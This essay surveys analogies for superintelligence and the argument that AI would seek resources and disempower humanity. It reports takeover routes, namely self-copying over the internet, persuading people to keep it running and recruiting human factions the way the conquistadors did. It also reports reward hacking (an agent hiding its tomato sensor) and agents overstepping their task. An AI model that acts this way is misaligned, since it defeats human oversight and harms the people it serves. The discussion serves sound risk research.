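# Analogies for superintelligence and the argument that it would seek resources

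## What the argument says and the terms it uses

A superintelligence is an AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all kinds of mental work. Nobody has built one yet. Writers have warned since the nineteenth century that machines could come to rule people, and more recent authors add that a superintelligence could wipe people out. They often say that people would be to the machine roughly what ants or gorillas now are to people. Behind these comparisons is the argument that an AI with almost any goal would have reason to acquire resources, and would do so at human expense. Resources here are matter, energy, computing power, money and anything else an agent can use for many purposes.

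### The argument in five steps

Authors divide the argument up in different ways, but most versions fit into five steps.

1. People will build AI that is far more capable than they are.
2. Its final goals, the things it wants for their own sake, may differ from theirs.
3. For most goals, more resources help.
4. Humans use those resources or stand in the way of an AI that wants them, and the AI will not care what taking them does to people.
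5. Humans could not stop it.

If all five hold, humanity loses control of its future and may not survive.

The comparisons bear on steps 1 and 5 and on the indifference in step 4. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) use them in all three ways in a recent restatement of the argument, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. They suggest that a superintelligence might be as far beyond people as people are beyond frogs or fieldmice (step 1). They liken humans who hope to control a superintelligence to small children who hope to control an adult (step 5). They illustrate the indifference with Stephen Hawking's remark about an engineer who floods an anthill without malice towards ants. The resource argument supports step 3 and the rest of step 4, because it gives a reason why a machine would want what people have. Neither the comparisons nor the resource argument gives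 much support to step 2, which rests on claims about how goals relate to intelligence and how well developers can instil them.

An objection to the comparisons therefore does not refute the resource argument, or vice versa. Someone who finds every animal comparison worthless can still accept steps 3 and 4, and can defend step 5 on other grounds. For example, Rendall and colleagues suggest that a superintelligence could spread copies of itself through the internet or persuade people to leave it running. In debate, the two arguments often appear separately. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of opinions about AI risk, broke speakers' reasoning into chains of claims. Fourteen chains, from 12 speakers, ran from misaligned goals through the pursuit of resources and self-preservation to the destruction of humanity. Another six, from four speakers, went straight from the gap in intelligence to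 the claim that humans could not control the AI.

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) gives a more detailed version of the argument, with six premises about what will happen by 2070. The first is that it will become feasible to build AI that plans, understands how power works and beats the best humans at tasks such as science and strategy. The second is that there will be strong incentives to build it. The third is that systems that would never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than systems that would but still look attractive enough to deploy. The fourth is that some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways and cause more than a trillion dollars of damage. The fifth is that the problem will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power. The sixth is that this loss will be an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction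 of humanity's long-term potential.

Carlsmith estimates the probability of each premise on the assumption that the earlier ones are true, then multiplies the estimates to get the probability that all of them are true. Two people who both find every premise likely can therefore reach very different overall probabilities. For example, five premises at 80% each give about 33%, while five at 95% give about 77%. Carlsmith's own overall estimate was about 5% in April 2021 and more than 10% by May 2022.

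*AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2025) starts from the ways humanity could survive. It reduces the argument to two premises, that AI will become extremely powerful and that if it does it will destroy humanity, and identifies four ways in which one of them could fail. Scientific barriers could halt progress, or humanity could ban the research; either would defeat step 1. The AI's goals could keep it from destroying people, which would defeat step 2 or step 4. Or people could reliably detect and disable any AI that aimed to destroy them, which would make step 5 false. Humanity is destroyed only if all four protections fail. But a sceptic who finds the story of destruction speculative still has to explain which protection will hold, and that explanation may be just as speculative.

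### Goals, intelligence and control

A superintelligence would be better than the best accountants, physicists and negotiators at their whole jobs. Pocket calculators are better than every accountant only at arithmetic, and no firm has replaced its accountants with them. *The Problem* (2024), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned about such systems, defines the term slightly more strictly, as AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, including military ones.

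MIRI argues for step 1 by saying that nothing special happens at the human level. In three days, the Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero went from knowing nothing about the game to being able to beat any human player, and transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so the example alone is weak support for a claim about all mental work. MIRI also expects a feedback loop in which AI improves AI. Rendall and colleagues think its early stages may already be visible, since coding agents now play a large part in AI engineering.

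A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps with a final goal. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gives the example of filling in a tax return. Hardly anyone has a drive to do this, but people with very different lives do it because the trouble that follows if they don't would interfere with nearly everything else they want. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals likewise share many instrumental goals, including survival and resources. According to Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, this thesis is the most common reason for thinking that a misaligned AI would take power from humanity.

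Step 2 draws on the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. A locksmith and a burglar, for example, may understand locks equally well. Orthogonal means "at right angles", like the axes of a graph. If one axis shows intelligence and the other shows goals, a position on one does not fix the position on the other. The thesis depends partly on Bostrom's definition of intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. This definition does not include wisdom or decency, so a machine that cared only about calculating the digits of pi could still be extremely intelligent. Bostrom allows for exceptions, such as a mind too simple to hold a complicated goal.

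The orthogonality thesis is about which goals an AI could have, not which it is likely to have, let alone which are likely for an AI that has learned from human writing. *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?*, a forum post about a paper in the philosophy journal *Ratio*, reconstructs the case for existential risk from only two premises: that a superintelligence is possible and would escape human control, and that the orthogonality thesis is true. Those premises show at most that a superintelligence might have a goal at odds with human existence. Steps 3 and 4 are meant to get from "might" to "probably would" by applying to most goals, including ones that have nothing to do with people.

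Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI pursues and what its developers or users intend. Something similar happens when a call centre pays employees per call and they start hanging up early. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, describes a case from AI research in which developers rewarded an agent for seeing fewer tomatoes that needed water. The agent put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. Thorstad also points out that misalignment need not be dangerous. An AI that valued people's drinking green tea slightly too much would count as misaligned without being a threat. The argument requires misalignment severe enough that the AI would accept humanity's ruin to achieve its goal.

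Some versions of the argument also describe the AI as an expected-utility maximiser, an agent that picks the action with the highest average value, weighting each outcome by its probability. Suppose a driver cares only about average travel time. The motorway takes 20 minutes on nine days out of ten and 90 minutes on the tenth, an average of 27, while the back road always takes 30. A maximiser takes the motorway every morning, despite the risk of a 90-minute trip. Such an agent also has no built-in point at which it has enough. It will get more of something whenever that raises the average even slightly without sacrificing anything else it values. Assuming that an AI is a maximiser makes the resource argument easier to state, but it is a strong assumption about real systems. Thorstad doubts that artificial agents obviously fit the description, and Carlsmith, who is much more worried than Thorstad,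 deliberately avoids relying on it.

Disempowerment is the permanent loss of humanity's control over its own future, with or without extinction. Humanity could end up like an old man under a guardianship that no court can lift, who is warm and well fed but has no say in where he lives. Authors differ on which losses of control they count. Cappelen and colleagues distinguish extinction or near-extinction, a loss of autonomy in which people can no longer make meaningful choices, and a loss of political control alone, which leaves people free in their private lives. Their estimates of existential risk exclude only the last of these, so they are not directly comparable with estimates of extinction alone.

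### How an analogy works, and when it is evidence

An analogy uses a familiar case, the source, to explain a less familiar one, the target. *Analogy* (Gentner, 2025) locates the similarity in the relations between the parts of each case, which can match even if the parts themselves have nothing in common. When people compare a superintelligence with humans among gorillas, the source is humans and gorillas, the target is AI and humans, and the relation they apply to both is that the more intelligent party decides the fate of the other. The analogy can therefore hold even though a computer is nothing like an ape, but it would face a serious objection if something other than intelligence gave humans their power over gorillas, because the relation would then not hold even in the source.

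The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* sets out the usual form of the argument. The source resembles the target in some known respects; the source has a further feature; so the target probably has that feature too, or one like it. The conclusion never follows with certainty, and the strength of its support varies enormously. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann noticed that a new compound, meperidine, had a chemical structure similar to morphine's and made the tails of mice curl into an S, an effect researchers had previously seen only with morphine. He guessed that it might share morphine's narcotic effect, and tests on animals and then people showed that it was an effective painkiller. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid observed that other planets orbit the sun and turn on their axes as the Earth does, and that several have moons, and concluded that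 they might well have inhabitants. Both arguments have the same form, but Schaumann's was much better because a drug's structure strongly influences its effects, while having a moon has little obvious connection with having inhabitants.

Some analogies are evidence for a conclusion, while others only help a reader picture a conclusion that rests on other grounds. One way to tell is to delete the comparison and see whether the conclusion loses any support. If Rendall and colleagues deleted the comparison with small children, their points about copying and persuasion would remain, so the comparison is mostly illustration. But when a writer argues that humans dominate other species because of their intelligence, and that more intelligent machines would therefore dominate humans, the comparison with animals is evidence. The argument then depends heavily on whether intelligence really explains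 human dominance. Carlsmith considers the chimpanzee version of this argument, calls it "suggestive, but far from airtight", and builds his six premises separately.

An analogy can also give a modest reason to take an idea seriously. Darwin thought the analogy with breeding domestic animals made natural selection only very slightly more probable, but that was enough to make the idea worth testing against a large body of facts. A comparison with animals could likewise be a reason to investigate the danger from superintelligence, without showing how likely that danger is.

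### Early history

The comparison is much older than the general argument that almost any goal gives a machine reason to seek resources, which Stephen Omohundro made in 2008 and Bostrom in 2012. In 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler wrote in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, that people were "creating our own successors" and would one day be to machines what horses and dogs are to people. He expected the machines to treat humans kindly because they would depend on them for food and repairs, but he still called for every machine to be destroyed immediately. Turing (1951), in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme, expected thinking machines to surpass humans and at some stage take control, and referred to Butler's novel *Erewhon*. The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on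 wartime codebreaking, explained how machines might surpass humans. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, reasoned that a machine better than any human at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, which would cause an "intelligence explosion". The first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good opened the paper by saying that human survival depended on building one early. Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an excerpt from his book on AI, quotes a 1998 biographical note in which Good suspected that "survival" should read "extinction", because international competition would keep people from preventing a takeover.

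### Three camps

One camp accepts the argument more or less whole. MIRI, which takes the strongest position in this camp, expects human extinction if researchers build superintelligence with anything like present methods. Others, such as Rendall and colleagues, accept the reasoning with less confidence. They are unsure whether a superintelligence's goals would conflict with human ones, but think the possibility is grave enough to justify avoiding a race between the United States and China.

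A second camp rejects the comparisons or the resource step. Thorstad disputes the resource step, particularly the inference from "power would be useful to this agent" to "this agent will take it". He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. He argues that defenders of the argument must show that an AI would lack such scruples to the point of accepting catastrophe for humanity, and that the leading arguments do not show this.

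The third camp accepts that a superintelligence would seek resources but expects humans to survive. In Butler's early version of this view, machines rule and look after people as people look after horses and dogs, because the machines need them. A machine that could maintain itself would not need people, so later versions require another reason to expect survival. Perhaps sparing people would take very little of the AI's resources, or humans could catch and disable dangerous systems in time. Humans could survive and still be disempowered. Butler thought that people would probably be better off as domestic animals than in their present wild state, but he still wanted to go to war with the machines.

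## The case for comparisons with ants, gorillas, chess engines and conquerors

People who warn about superintelligence now rarely use Butler's comparison with horses and dogs. They prefer ants, gorillas, chess engines, aliens and the peoples whom Europeans conquered. Each comparison implies a different relation between humans and a superintelligence, and some are much better evidence than others, though debaters often treat them as interchangeable.

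### Ants and gorillas

In October 2015 the physicist Stephen Hawking took questions on Reddit. A teacher of AI, tired of discussing *The Terminator* with students, asked whether it was naive to dismiss the idea of evil AI. *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI* (Tegmark, 2015) reprints the answer: "The real risk with AI isn't malice but competence." Hawking then gave the example of an engineer whose hydroelectric project is going to flood an anthill, which is "too bad for the ants".

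The anthill story illustrates how an AI could harm people through indifference once it has a reason to want what they have. It doesn't explain what that reason would be, because the dam is a premise of the story. A biologist in the same session asked why an AI, which has not been through billions of years of natural selection, would compete with people for anything. Hawking replied with the resource argument, which he credited to Omohundro.

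*My thoughts on AI safety* (Smith, 2025) uses ants to make a different point, about ignorance. It compares people who discuss superintelligence to ants five million years ago wondering what humans would do to their anthills in 2025. If the comparison is apt, it counts equally against confident predictions of disaster and of safety.

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argued that humans owe their dominance to capabilities that other animals' brains lack. In his view, the fate of gorillas therefore now depends more on people than on gorillas, and the fate of people would depend in the same way on a superintelligence. *The Philosopher of Doomsday*, a New Yorker profile of Bostrom, says that humans dominate the planet while gorillas are close to annihilation.

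Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, named the "gorilla problem" in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). A Cato Institute review quotes his definition of it as the problem of whether humans can keep "their supremacy and autonomy" in a world with much more intelligent machines. Russell adds that the ancestors of gorillas accidentally produced the human lineage about ten million years ago. That makes gorillas a closer match than ants, because people would also be creating something more intelligent than themselves.

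The gorilla comparison illustrates how one species' fate can depend on another. Many people are fond of gorillas and pay to protect them, yet gorillas are still endangered, so a weaker species can do badly even when much of the stronger one wishes it well. Campanella (2024) notes in *Which AI Risks Matter?* that humans and gorillas share almost 98% of their genes. Shared genes are a poor measure of shared ability, since a small genetic change can have large effects, so this figure doesn't show that a slight advantage in ability is enough to give one species power over another. Gorillas had no say in what humans would be like, but people, as Bostrom himself points out, get to make the first move with superintelligence.

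In *You are no longer the smartest type of thing on Earth*, Smith (2026) compares living with superintelligence to living with a pet stronger than its owner. His pet rabbit bit his finger by accident, and he needed a plaster. If his pet had been a tiger, he would have died. People mostly keep pets that they can physically restrain if training fails, and until now they have not had to apply that rule to intelligence.

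### How small the human range may be

Step 1 of the argument requires that intelligence can exceed the human level, and two well-known drawings illustrate how far it might. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, described one of them in *My Childhood Role Model* (2008). In everyday life the scale of intelligence seems to run from the village idiot to Einstein, because humans only deal socially with other humans. He replaces this with a longer line on which the mouse, the chimp, the village idiot and Einstein all sit near the left end.

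Urban (2015), in *The Artificial Intelligence Revolution*, drew intelligence as a staircase with a species on each step. A chimp can learn what a skyscraper is, but it will never understand that anybody built it. A machine two steps above humans would be about as far above them as they are above chimps. A machine on the second-highest step would be to people "as we are to ants", and could try for years to explain the simplest part of what it knew and still fail. Urban does not think speed alone would produce such a gap, because a chimp whose brain ran thousands of times faster still couldn't assemble a complicated model with a set of tools.

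Neither drawing has a unit of measurement, so the spacing reflects the judgement of whoever drew it. The drawings can't show that anything could occupy the upper steps, or that researchers could build it. They do correct the mistake of putting Einstein near the top of the scale merely because nobody has met anything smarter.

### Chess engines

In chess, machines already outclass people, and ratings measure by how much. Chess also shows how someone can predict a defeat without being able to predict the winning moves. In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Yudkowsky asks what it means to believe that Garry Kasparov is a brilliant player if you have no idea what he will play. He imagines Kasparov facing an ordinary grandmaster, "Mr. G". A weak player guessing the next move can only choose whatever looks best to him, so he makes the same guess for both men. His belief that Kasparov is better affects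 only his prediction of the result.

Defenders use the chess comparison to answer people who demand to know exactly how a superintelligence would beat humanity. They argue that anyone who could work out its best moves would play as well as it does. This is a fair reply, but it doesn't establish that the AI would win. People expect Kasparov to win at chess because of his long record, and no AI has a similar record of taking over the world.

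The Elo rating system turns a difference in skill into a predicted result. The weaker player's expected score is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(gap/400))

where the gap is the difference between the two ratings, a win counts as one point and a draw as half a point. If the players are equal, the gap is zero, 10^0 is 1, and each expects half the points. With a gap of 400, the weaker player expects 1/11, or about 9%. With a gap of 800, the figure is 1/101, or just under 1%. A strong club player rated 2000 can therefore expect about one point from a hundred games against one of the world's best, rated 2800. That point could be a single win or two draws.

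Normal chess begins with equal armies, whereas a new AI would begin with a tiny share of the world's resources. A closer match is a game at odds, in which the stronger side gives up a piece before the first move. Volunteers have trained versions of Leela Chess Zero, a free chess engine, for such games. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) and its *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), both by the grandmaster Larry Kaufman, give these results:

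| Leela gives up | Time per player | Opponents | Result for Leela |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rook | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | 17 players at a club event, average rating 2166 | 18 wins, 8 draws, 5 losses |
| A rook | Mostly 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | Grandmasters in the world's top 50, average rating 2714 | 39 wins, 11 draws, 9 losses |
| A queen, for the opponent's knight | Mostly 3 minutes in total | Mainly international masters | More than 86% of the points after 300 games |
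| A queen, for the opponent's knight | 3 minutes, plus 1 second a move | Jeffery Xiong, an elite grandmaster | Lost by 14 points to 20 |

At the club event in Jerusalem, Leela scored 22 points out of 31, or 71%. The Elo formula predicts that score for a player rated about 155 points above the opposition, so Leela performed at a rating of about 2321 despite starting without a rook. It ran on a home computer and played at blitz speed, with up to 12 games at once. Kaufman estimates that in slow games a human would need a rating of about 2400 to break even with an extra rook, and about 2600, the level of a strong grandmaster, with an extra knight.

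Leela keeps the position complicated until its opponent makes mistakes. Everyone who won at rook odds in Jerusalem played with at least 97% accuracy, as measured by another engine, and some players lost with more than 90%. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, an amateur's analysis of the bots' games, says that playing against Leela "feels like playing chess while tired", in that you keep blundering and the blunders seem to be your own fault.

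Engines can also overcome larger handicaps than before. *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (Marcogio9, 2024) reports that the engine Komodo Dragon had the best result until then in official knight-odds matches against grandmasters, scoring a third of the points with 3 wins, 8 draws and 10 losses.

But the same games show that resources can beat skill. Xiong won his match, and extra thinking time helps the human a great deal. Leela's performance at rook odds fell from about 2909 in blitz to 2321 in slow games. Kaufman puts the usual difference in quality between the two speeds at about 500 points, so extra time seems to help a player more when they start ahead. The engine has also had a lot of practice against human weaknesses. According to a comment on *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, its developers train it against networks that imitate human players, and by December 2025 the bots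 had played more than a million games. An AI could study people just as thoroughly but could not practise taking over the real world a million times. Humanity would be in a good position if it started well ahead and had plenty of time to think.

### The conquest of the Aztecs and Incas

Conquerors can persuade some of their opponents' forces to change sides, which a chess player can't do, and this is central to the best-known historical comparison. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, a post for the research group AI Impacts, Kokotajlo (2020) argued against a simple model of AI takeover. In this model, an AI starts out in one laboratory with hardly any money or equipment, so it would need godlike technology to overpower the rest of the world. Kokotajlo, who says he is no historian, thought the conquistadors were counterexamples.

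By his figures, Hernán Cortés landed in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec empire had several million people, more than 200,000 of them in the capital, Tenochtitlan. Cortés found allies who resented Aztec rule, got into the capital by asking for an audience, and took the emperor hostage. When the Spanish governor sent a force twice the size of his to arrest him, he defeated it and recruited the survivors. The capital then rose against him, and he fought his way out with heavy losses. While he gathered a new army, smallpox swept through the country. In May 1521 he attacked the city with about 1,000 Spaniards and 80,000 to 200,000 native warriors, and won. The Spanish later broke their treaties with their native allies.

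Francisco Pizarro reached the even larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, during an epidemic and a civil war. He told the emperor Atahualpa that he came in peace, ambushed him at their meeting, and gave orders through him before having him killed. The Spanish then ruled through puppet emperors. One, Manco Inca, rebelled and destroyed four columns of Spanish reinforcements, but could not retake the capital. Spain did not have full control until 1572.

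Kokotajlo expected a third case from the same period, looked for one, and found Afonso de Albuquerque. Between 1506 and 1513, Afonso seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean, usually with about a thousand Portuguese soldiers. His enemies had gunpowder, and in several battles they had more cannons than he did.

Kokotajlo concludes that a small force with only somewhat better technology and cunning than its enemies can sometimes conquer a large region quickly, even if it has few resources, knows little about the region and is quarrelling internally. He doubts that weapons fully explain Cortés's conquest of Mexico. He does not think 500 local warriors would have taken it if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them and gone home. In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a talk he gave a few months later, he says conquest is largely a matter of persuading people to obey.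 People back the claimant they expect others to back, so each victory brings allies for the next battle. An AI might likewise begin as an adviser to one human faction and end up as its ruler.

Matthew Barnett objected in the comments on the post that disease was the main reason the conquests succeeded. Smallpox had killed the previous Inca emperor and his heir before Pizarro arrived, which set off the civil war, and it wrecked the Aztec chain of command. Europeans did not manage to conquer African societies with similar or weaker technology until the late nineteenth century, which Barnett attributes to Africans' immunity to Old World diseases. If he is right, the conquests are weaker evidence for the power of cunning.

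Kokotajlo replied that disease played no part in Afonso's success, and that Cortés had already seized the emperor and allied with the Tlaxcalans when smallpox struck. He also argued that even if disease cut the strength of the native empires by 90%, the Europeans still beat opponents a thousand times their size instead of ten thousand times, which would be astonishing. Barnett answered that a society that loses nine people in ten keeps less than a tenth of its power, because the survivors can no longer organise themselves. He also pointed out that Afonso mostly took trading ports, not whole civilisations. Kokotajlo added that his conclusion might hold only in times of chaos, but withdrew this caveat after reading three long histories.

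Local allies are a more serious problem for the usual picture of a few hundred men against millions. Kokotajlo himself estimates that native allies made up 98% of Cortés's army. One commenter on the talk, citing *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, pointed out that the indigenous peoples were rivals who looked for partners against the strongest local power, and that some found the Spanish useful. Another problem is that the evidence for exceptional Spanish cunning comes partly from the conquerors' own letters and memoirs. Gardiner notes in *The Aztec Empire*, a paper in a student history journal, that these writings recast the conquest as a just war and portrayed the native population as childlike.

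Kokotajlo can accept the point about allies, because recruiting them is the method he describes. The cases show that a small group can gain rule over a far larger population mainly by using other people's armies. His stronger claim, that a slight advantage is enough even without an epidemic or a civil war, relies mostly on the example of Afonso. Since both sides were human, none of the cases shows how much greater intelligence would add.

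Smith applies the comparison to all of humanity. According to Huxiu's *迎接被深度“去权”的未来* (2026), a Chinese article about his essay, he thinks the arrival of Europeans in North America is the best historical precedent for AI. He compares whole systems rather than individual minds. Native Americans soon learned to use guns and horses, but they could not match European shipbuilding, companies and bureaucracies. Millions of their descendants are alive today, but as peoples they lost control of their future, which is disempowerment without extinction. Smith compares people who ask whether AI will take their jobs to a Sioux in 1840 who asks whether the settlers will take his buffalo, when he stands to lose the buffalo and much more.

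### Aliens

Cortés and the Aztecs could at least recognise greed, fear and revenge in each other. People who compare AI to an alien doubt that humans could read its motives so easily. OpenAI's chief scientist made the comparison in the title of his September 2026 essay, *An Alien Mind*, where he writes that AI is "grown more than designed" (Pachocki, 2026). Developers repeat a simple optimisation step an enormous number of times, which produces a system whose overall behaviour they can't fully describe. Because this process is so different from the one that produced human minds, he argues, "we cannot assume it adheres to human principles by default". Developers also can't assume that an AI will extend a principle to new situations as a person would.

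He gives an example from his own company, OpenAI. In an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents followed a rule against manipulating people but took other actions that were outside their task and against the spirit of what they had learned. A person who understood the reason for the rule would probably have seen that the same reason ruled out those actions too.

Unlike any real aliens, today's AI systems have learned from human writing, but Pachocki's points about training and generalisation don't depend on the comparison with aliens. The word "alien" is mainly a warning against assuming that a machine that talks like a person has a person's motives.

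### What ants could ask of humans

In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, changes Hawking's story so that the humans care only about the ants, rather than not at all. He supposes that ants had somehow been able to make humans serve them, and asks what the ants could have requested. He needs the analogy because a superintelligence would probably have options that no human could think of, so no author can give an example of one, but an author can describe human options that no ant could think of.

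The chapter consists largely of seven short memoirs by humans who serve ants. In the first, the humans build bridges for their colonies and spear anteaters, as any ant would wish. But they have never studied the world, because no ant could have asked them to, so when a disease arrives, the colonies die. In the second, the humans get satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they breed them on vast farms and release them beside the colonies to spear them. The ants could not have forbidden this in advance, and they cannot understand it afterwards because they have no concept of a farm.

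Conitzer then considers three safeguards. Some humans are allowed to study in their spare time but can still do only their old jobs, so they identify the fungus that is killing the ants and do nothing about it. Others are allowed only to give the ants information, much as some researchers propose to build AI that only answers questions, but nobody can explain infection to an ant. Still others are allowed to take any action that an ant would recognise, so they can steer a sick ant away from the nest but can't develop a fungicide.

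The last two memoirs give the humans much more freedom. In one, they must leave the anthill unchanged, and turn planet after planet into laboratories to protect it. In the other, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences tries to work out what ants would want if they understood physics, and decides that some would like to travel at nearly the speed of light. Conitzer doubts that the Council's question has an answer, since an ant that understood physics would no longer be much like an ant.

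The memoirs raise a problem that the anthill comparison leaves out. Even a superintelligence that did exactly what people wanted could fail them, because people can only want things they have concepts for. If people restrict it to actions they understand, they lose most of its help, but without that restriction they can't judge what it is doing.

How serious this is depends on whether humans resemble ants in the relevant way. Ants can't learn what a fungus is, but humans have language, teachers and science, and with enough help could perhaps understand anything. Conitzer thinks this is possible but sees no reason to be confident of it, and notes that people still have little intuitive grasp of quantum physics after a century. He also concedes that some of the memoirs may not be so bad. Humanity might settle for staying safe, even if it missed most of the universe's opportunities.

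### What defenders think the comparisons establish

At their most careful, defenders of these comparisons claim only that an AI could be far more intelligent than people and could do great harm without malice. This claim doesn't require the gap to match the one between people and ants.

Defenders of these comparisons can point to evolution as evidence that a large gap in intelligence is possible. As Hawking said in the answers that Tegmark reprints, humans evolved to be smarter than their ape-like ancestors, so a thing can clearly become more intelligent than what it came from. Conitzer adds that humans appeared very recently, which makes it unlikely that they are close to the limit of intelligence. In chess, the gap already exists. A home computer can give up its queen for a knight and still beat most masters at blitz. Anyone who thinks no such gap could open in science, strategy or persuasion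 needs to explain how those differ from chess.

The engineer has no malice towards the ants, and people have brought gorillas close to extinction mostly by clearing forests and hunting for their own purposes. Defenders conclude that people should take little comfort in an AI feeling no hatred, or feeling nothing at all. People would be safe if it cared enough about them to give something up for their sake, or if they could still stop it.

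## The case against these comparisons

Many critics of the gorilla and ant analogies take the dangers of AI seriously. They object that the analogies persuade people without giving them good reasons, or that they match AI in the wrong respects.

### Analogies mistaken for arguments

Matthew Barnett, who had argued with Kokotajlo about smallpox, made a general case against AI analogies in 2024. His ten examples included an engineered virus, a demon summoned through a portal, and an octopus imagined by people who have studied only sea snails. He accepted that such analogies can help explain an idea, but objected that listeners mistake them for arguments and come away with a detailed, undefended picture of how AI will behave.

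Barnett also thinks speakers choose comparisons for effect. Ajeya Cotra, who researches AI risk, compared training an AI to raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee, which may be sweet when small but maul you as an adult. Barnett asks why she didn't choose a golden retriever. The two kinds of animal show that a careful upbringing can fail or succeed, but not how likely failure is for AI. To estimate that from analogies, he says, you would have to look for all the relevant cases, including counterexamples. Gorillas have done badly under human dominance and rats have done well, so the results would be mixed. Barak (2023), in *Metaphors for AI, and why I don’t like them*, is similarly suspicious of predictions that AI will certainly have some effect "because it is just like X", though he often uses metaphors in teaching.

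One commenter replied that Barnett had nothing better to offer, since the AI in question doesn't exist yet and his own "straightforward extrapolation" from current systems also assumes that the future will resemble something familiar. Another said that Barnett's picture of the future, in which AIs are born into human society and befriend hundreds of millions of people, sounds like a description of children. A reader who had just been told about inscrutable aliens would find the same picture alarming. Barnett answered that he had clearly labelled the passage as evocative, not as an argument. Even so, it is hard to describe an AI that doesn't exist yet without comparing it to something familiar.

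A third commenter proposed that writers pair each analogy with a plausible rival, then explain why theirs fits better or where AI falls between the two. This works well for Cotra's chimpanzee and Barnett's retriever. People can raise either animal from birth, but the retriever is safer because people bred its ancestors for thousands of years to live with them, and because it rarely kills anyone even if it bites. The pair therefore raises the questions of whether training changes an AI system as deeply as breeding changed dogs, and whether people could survive their mistakes. Comparing the animals doesn't settle either question, but both are much more useful than asking whether AI is "like" a chimpanzee.

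### Built by people and trained on human text

Humans design AI systems, decide which to keep, and write the text they learn from, whereas gorillas did none of this for humans. Natural selection favoured human ancestors who survived and reproduced, regardless of the effect on other apes. Developers reward a model for being useful to people and can withdraw it if it isn't. Barnett expects AI systems to share most human concepts because they learn from human writing, and expects companies to make them trustworthy because customers will want that. On this view, domestic animals are a better comparison than gorillas or aliens. Barnett says he gets much more pushback for comparing AI to domestic animals than to aliens, even though people have no experience of aliens.

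Defenders can accept all this and still doubt that the developers' influence is strong enough. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* includes the argument that AI systems are "powerful black boxes". Developers start with a random system and repeatedly modify it towards the behaviour they want, without understanding the mechanisms that result. They can reward only what they can observe, so a model that behaves well because it cares about people may get the same score as one that behaves well for another reason. AI Impacts responds that people have long used and improved living things without understanding how they work. But dog breeders had thousands of years to correct their mistakes, and none of those mistakes could have ended humanity.

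Learning from human text also helps less than it may seem to. It can teach a model what people value, but the same text contains lies and manipulation, and a model can understand a value without sharing it. The agents in Pachocki's example had learned from human writing and still followed a rule while ignoring its purpose.

A related dispute concerns evolution. Nate Soares of MIRI points out that natural selection optimised apes for passing on their genes, yet the humans it produced don't have that as their goal, and many use contraception. He expects AI training to fail in a similar way. Barnett, following the AI researcher Quintin Pope, replies that evolution is the wrong comparison, because training a model is more like the way each person learns values during their lifetime, from their own rewards and surprises, than like selecting genes. A commenter then asked whether humans are born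 with tendencies that make them much easier to bring up than an AI would be. If so, the kind of upbringing that gives children good values may not work on an AI.

People make AI, which is a good reason not to infer its motives from what humans have done to gorillas. This objection applies mainly to step 2 of the argument, whether an AI's goals would differ from human ones. It does not show that people could stop an AI whose goals turned out badly.

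### What separates humans from chimpanzees

The animal comparisons assume that humans dominate other apes because humans are more intelligent. Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, argues that this is at best half true. Chimpanzees have better working memory than humans and can beat them at some video games. They lack symbolic language and technology that improves from one generation to the next, both of which developed mostly after humans had appeared. Early humans presumably had much the same potential to learn as people today, but nobody had yet developed physics or farming. Human power therefore comes largely from knowledge and technology that people shared and built on over thousands of years.

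Vinding calls these changes steps from zero to one, and argues that nobody can repeat them. A machine might predict the motion of the planets slightly better than astronomers do, but it can't repeat the step from having no physics to having some. If he is right, comparing one AI with one human is misleading, because the AI would face humanity together with its libraries, laboratories and computers.

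He also rejects the idea that people could understand a superintelligence no better than a chimpanzee understands people. He quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who says goldfish fail to understand humans mainly because goldfish seem unable to think abstractly at all. People can think abstractly, and already know something about minds, economies and the limits of physics. Vinding also quotes the writer Ramez Naam, who points out that even a computer built around a star could not send signals faster than light.

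Vinding uses chess ratings to question the drawings that put Einstein just above the village idiot. A beginner is rated about 300, and the highest rating any human has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2882. Vinding cites estimates that perfect play would rate around 3600. That puts Carlsen about 2,600 points above the beginner and only about 700 below perfection. Computers needed more than four decades and about a million times more computing power to get from beating a novice to beating Kasparov.

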